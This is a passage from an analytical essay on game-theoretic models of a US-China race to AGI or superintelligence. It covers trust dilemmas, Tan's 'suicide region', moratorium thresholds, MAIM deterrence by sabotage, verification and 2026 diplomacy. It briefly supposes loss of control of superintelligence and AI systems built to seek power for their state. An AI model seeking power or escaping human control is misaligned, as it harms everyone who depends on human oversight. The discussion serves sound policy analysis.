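Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also find a trust dilemma, but they start by accepting that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage would give rivals reason to attack the project, make a loss of control catastrophic, and let whoever controlled the system overthrow democracy at home. A lone racer faces all of these dangers, so it does worse than under mutual restraint. Their argument therefore avoids the problem of applying the risks only when both sides race.

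In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also show restraint is above 1/9, or about 11%. But they also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, and cares only about avoiding both, it should build the system. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% confident that China will too.

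Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition for each kind of game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to get AGI first. The first gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

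(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating alone. If the first country gets 10, the second gets 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. If the shared loss *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma. Even then, holding back prevents the catastrophe only if the rival holds back too. Holding back is the better choice when *p* times *c* is greater than the gain from accelerating, so *p* must be above 2/3 if *c* is 3, but only above 1/4 if *c* is 8.

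Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly between racing and restraint until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to come soon and careful development is more profitable in the meantime. Careful development could be more profitable if hasty products caused expensive accidents, but faster developers may well earn more.

The most pessimistic result comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first takes nearly the whole prize, but both sides suffer if it is misaligned. Suppose AGI has a value *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*, while a catastrophe costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

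- for the leader, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Take an 80% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a catastrophe cost of 100. Deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 26.25, but it beats following whenever *V* is above 1.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Raising the catastrophe cost to 1,000 moves the top of the region to 251.25 but leaves the bottom at 1.25, so players don't become more cautious.

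The result assumes that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will, and at the same risk, so neither side can choose an outcome in which both wait. Tan explains that he models a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice before it starts. His result is therefore compatible with a trust dilemma, in which racing is also the best response to a rival that races. But it suggests that an agreement may be much harder to reach once each side is sure the other is about to deploy.

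In Tan's model, doubts about dominance do little to discourage racing unless they are very large. In the example above, the follower would need to get about 49% of the prize to close the suicide region. Each side also has more reason to deploy first if it thinks its AGI would be safer than its rival's, and that reason grows stronger the worse a catastrophe would be.

### When would a moratorium be in a country's interest?

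Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, replace the illustrative payoffs with a model that calculates them. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make development as safe as possible. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- *Δ* is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, with 0 meaning parity.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 a safe loss is as good as a safe win.
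- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *σ* is technological uncertainty. A high value makes the result of the contest depend less on capability and speed.
- *s* is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15% risk of catastrophe that the authors base loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

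A state has one threshold for pausing when its rival pauses and a higher one for pausing even when its rival races. If *q* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

These thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption, racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

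At parity, *q* is 0.5 and the thresholds are the same for both states.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

The winner's advantage is smaller in the middle row, which supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that doubts about dominance favour restraint. Greater uncertainty favours restraint even more in this example, because speed is then less likely to decide the result and a state gains less from it.

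With *W* at 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a loss of control is worth −*C*. Someone who thinks the gap between defeat and extinction is ten times the gap between victory and defeat should therefore pause whatever the rival does, while someone who thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction should race. For views in between, the choice depends on how likely the rival is to pause. With *W* still at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, restraint requires about a 79% chance that the rival will pause if *C* is 2, but only about 20% if *C* is 5.

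A capability gap can make agreement harder. If *Δ* is 0.2 and the other values stay the same, a *C* of 2 produces Subversion. The frontrunner still has about a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while its rival races, so it prefers to pause, while the laggard sees more to gain from racing.

Mutual restraint would probably be worth less than the model implies. In the model, when both states pause at parity, each still has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's superintelligence is certain to be safe. These assumptions fit careful development better than a ban. A real moratorium might postpone the benefits for decades, and states could not be certain of safety when it ended.

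## Can deterrence or cooperation keep rivals from racing?

A country has more reason to hold back if its rival will probably hold back too. So it matters whether the rival is already racing and, if not, whether anything can keep it from starting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. They consider two ways of preventing one, deterrence and cooperation, but firmly recommend only cooperation.

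### Is anyone racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that government investment was low, many models were open-weight, and researchers still moved between leading labs and between countries. A government that expected AGI to decide who dominates the world would presumably spend heavily, keep its researchers at home and hide its best models. They also cited a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge. He found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence about its investments supported the view that it was racing to AGI.

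If this is right, a country that starts racing may lead a rival to race that otherwise wouldn't have. That rival may decide that it must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AGI Racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

By late 2026 the evidence was more mixed. Chinese companies were still releasing open-weight models only a few months behind the American frontier, which is some evidence that China was not seeking world domination. But a company that is behind may also give models away to win users, so these releases are only a rough guide to what the Chinese government wants. Low state investment was never strong evidence either, because a government can race by leaving its companies unregulated and blocking its rival's access to chips while private investors pay for the data centres.

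When Rendall and colleagues returned to the question in October 2026, they pointed to less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, rather than to investment and talent. They also noted that the United States had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

That last sign soon weakened. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China could still buy the H200 with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips. He also said American labs needed to keep their lead.

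The United States therefore looks closer to racing than it did in 2025. There is still little evidence that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from US-associated actors, and they point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a stake in the matter. However, a state racing in secret would leave little public evidence, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves in public.

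### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence could stop rivals from racing even if they do not trust each other. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed one such deterrent, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state worried about its survival would find such attacks much cheaper and more reliable than investing heavily in a race. If every major power understands this, none builds superintelligence.

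Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike a rival's AI project before the project has hurt anyone. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, instead relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Suppose a racer gets 1 if its rival successfully sabotages the project. Racing alone is then worse on average than mutual restraint if the chance of successful sabotage is above one third. That chance depends on both the rival's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. A rival that is 50% likely to attack, and 60% likely to succeed if it does, has only a 30% chance of stopping the project, which is slightly too low to deter racing.

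Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the main attraction of MAIM is that, while it lasted, it would prevent a race and give researchers and governments more time to reduce the risks. They think it would be especially worth considering if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive strategic advantage was imminent and no better protection was available.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, could last. Sabotage works best against large, visible data centres, but dangerous projects will eventually stop needing them as algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites. MAIM could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently.

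Deterrence could also become more violent over time. Valuable AI projects will have strong security, and their own AI systems may find and fix software flaws faster than foreign spies can exploit them. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there, risking nuclear war.

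MAIM also works only if every important government already expects its rivals to regard advanced AI as so dangerous, or so powerful, that they would attack to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that some government may not, recalling a saying from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

Their last worry is that MAIM might encourage AI to seek power, because states locked in hostile deterrence would want systems that favour their own side and can prevail over a powerful adversary. But states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk. The extra time under MAIM could also help researchers solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot tell whether MAIM would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI overall, or whether it is more likely than a race to end in nuclear escalation.

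They conclude that MAIM "holds some promise" but that "whether deterrence should be pursued remains uncertain at this point".

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite three critiques of MAIM for further reasons it may be unstable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary on how to keep competition over AI stable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded that mutual sabotage probably won't work. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence is the best option available.

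The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues adds to the doubts, although MAIM is not its main subject. It describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. But they are not convinced that a state would start a preventive war to stop a rival's project. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

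These are also reasons to doubt MAIM, because a state that would not start a preventive war is unlikely to carry out MAIM's final threat. If the argument is right, a race is less likely to cause a war but also harder to deter.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out preventive war. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. MAIM's threat would then be most believable late in the project, when little time was left to act on it. A state that wanted to stop a project earlier would have to persuade others that it would risk war over a danger most people could not yet see.

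An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects deterrence altogether. Its reasoning matches Tan's "suicide region", in which both sides deploy unsafe AGI to avoid coming second, so the threat of mutual destruction no longer restrains them. This is a strong objection to the idea that fear of catastrophe alone will stop a race. It is weaker against MAIM, which is supposed to destroy a project before anyone can gain from it.

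### Rules, checks and penalties

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's preferred alternative is international cooperation. The strongest form would be an agreement between countries not to build AGI until it was safe enough. Countries could instead allow development to continue under shared rules, such as compulsory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous capabilities. If breaking the rules left developers worse off than following them, careful developers would have an advantage over reckless ones.

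Countries could also cooperate without a treaty on AGI. They could work together on alignment techniques, ways to prevent misuse and ways to help societies adapt. These projects are largely independent, so governments could start with the easiest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that governments would have a strong incentive to cooperate if they understood the dangers of racing. But a government can understand the dangers and still expect its rival to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assess how likely rivals are to cooperate enough.

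Verification and enforcement are meant to solve this problem. Verification means checking whether each party is keeping the agreement. Inspectors might, for example, monitor the large computing clusters that frontier development requires, but they would have to avoid learning too many commercial or military secrets. Enforcement means penalizing parties that cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would have to be very strong and admit that concrete proposals are scarce. They propose severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

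The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of detecting it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 1 point by cheating on an agreement to hold back. A penalty outweighs this gain if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat, a penalty of 1.25 points is roughly enough. If they have only a 25% chance, the penalty must be at least 4 points, which is the difference in payoff between racing alone and letting the other side race alone.

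Verification shares a weakness that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to MAIM. If dangerous AI eventually no longer needs big data centres, inspectors will have as much trouble finding it as saboteurs would. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms would make monitoring harder, but reply that frontier development may still need large clusters. That would help MAIM equally. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement, like deterrence, may therefore only buy time, though the parties to an agreement could use that time better if they did safety research together.

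Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that deterrence could provide time and that cooperation could make each year of it more productive. They add that too much hostility could make cooperation impossible.

### What happens when someone cheats?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, unlike deterrence, is unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation if its verification and enforcement are limited and agreed upon. This seems right as long as countries mostly comply. Regular inspections could correct false suspicions that might otherwise lead to an attack.

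A serious violation would be harder to handle. Suppose inspectors find a secret project that may be six months from superintelligence. Sanctions usually take longer than that to have an effect, and a government that expects to dominate the world soon may not care about them. The other parties would have to accept defeat, start racing themselves or attack the project, which is what MAIM threatens to do.

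Disputes over compliance with past arms agreements have ended very differently. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, without any military confrontation. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing Iraqi violations of disarmament obligations, and then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Like the radar, a secret AGI project would belong to a nuclear power, so attacking it would be very dangerous. But the radar did not threaten anyone with imminent defeat, so the United States could wait.

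An agreement would be safer if it required countries to stop well before the dangerous point. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who has worked on international efforts against money laundering, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing use. If these signs appeared, they would slow or pause particular kinds of development. Wagman accepts that verification can never be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is rational.

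Early limits would give sanctions and negotiations more time to work. They would also produce more false alarms and more arguments about whether a country had broken them. They are probably still worth setting, because a dispute over a suspicious jump in computing is less dangerous than one over a nearly finished superintelligence.

### Sharing safety research

Rivals can cooperate in some ways without trust or an agreement. Rendall and colleagues give more weight than the 2025 paper did to safety research that one country does and then shares freely. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share solutions to alignment. They compare this to the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing would also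 signal that a country did not want a race.

The comparison is imperfect because a permissive action link makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, while alignment research may make AI more useful to whoever controls it, including an aggressive government. Countries might therefore be more willing to share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour than methods for making AI obey.

Making a race safer could also make it harder to prevent. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Suppose shared research makes racing safer, adding 1 point to every outcome in which somebody races but nothing to mutual restraint. Holding back would then be better only if the rival were more than one-half likely to hold back too. Sharing would still be worthwhile if a race was likely anyway, because everyone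 would be safer in it.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a similar case for narrow cooperation in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They argue that the United States can benefit from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its own best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain cyber incidents caused by AI before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Such cooperation could reduce the damage from a race but would not give either side a reason to stop.

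### The diplomacy of 2026

Support for slowing down grew sharply in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It warned that these tools did not yet exist. Because the signatories know the technology well, their warning supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's admission that much of what cooperation requires is still missing.

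Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei described several possible agreements with China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argued that slowing development from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make it much safer.

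David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and suggested that if they refused, their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. The challenge is a fair test of their sincerity, but a company could sincerely want a rule that applied to everyone and still refuse to slow down alone because it would lose its business. Berkowitz also noted that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind.

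The two governments moved more slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Their September summit in Washington also ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

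Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

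Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that US-Chinese competition would not affect this agreement (AsiaOne).

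Sceptics can point out that none of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would reduce one danger of a race without preventing the race. An incident channel is a way to report problems and does not provide for inspections or penalties. Days before the summit, the US had also tightened the chip controls it uses to stay ahead.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that rivals rarely begin with the hardest agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit strategic missiles. Speaking about Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group similarly said that easier deals, such as those on farm trade, could build mutual trust (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). However, governments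 may not have nine years to work up to an agreement on AGI. People who expect AGI soon have the most reason to want an agreement, but little time to build one gradually.
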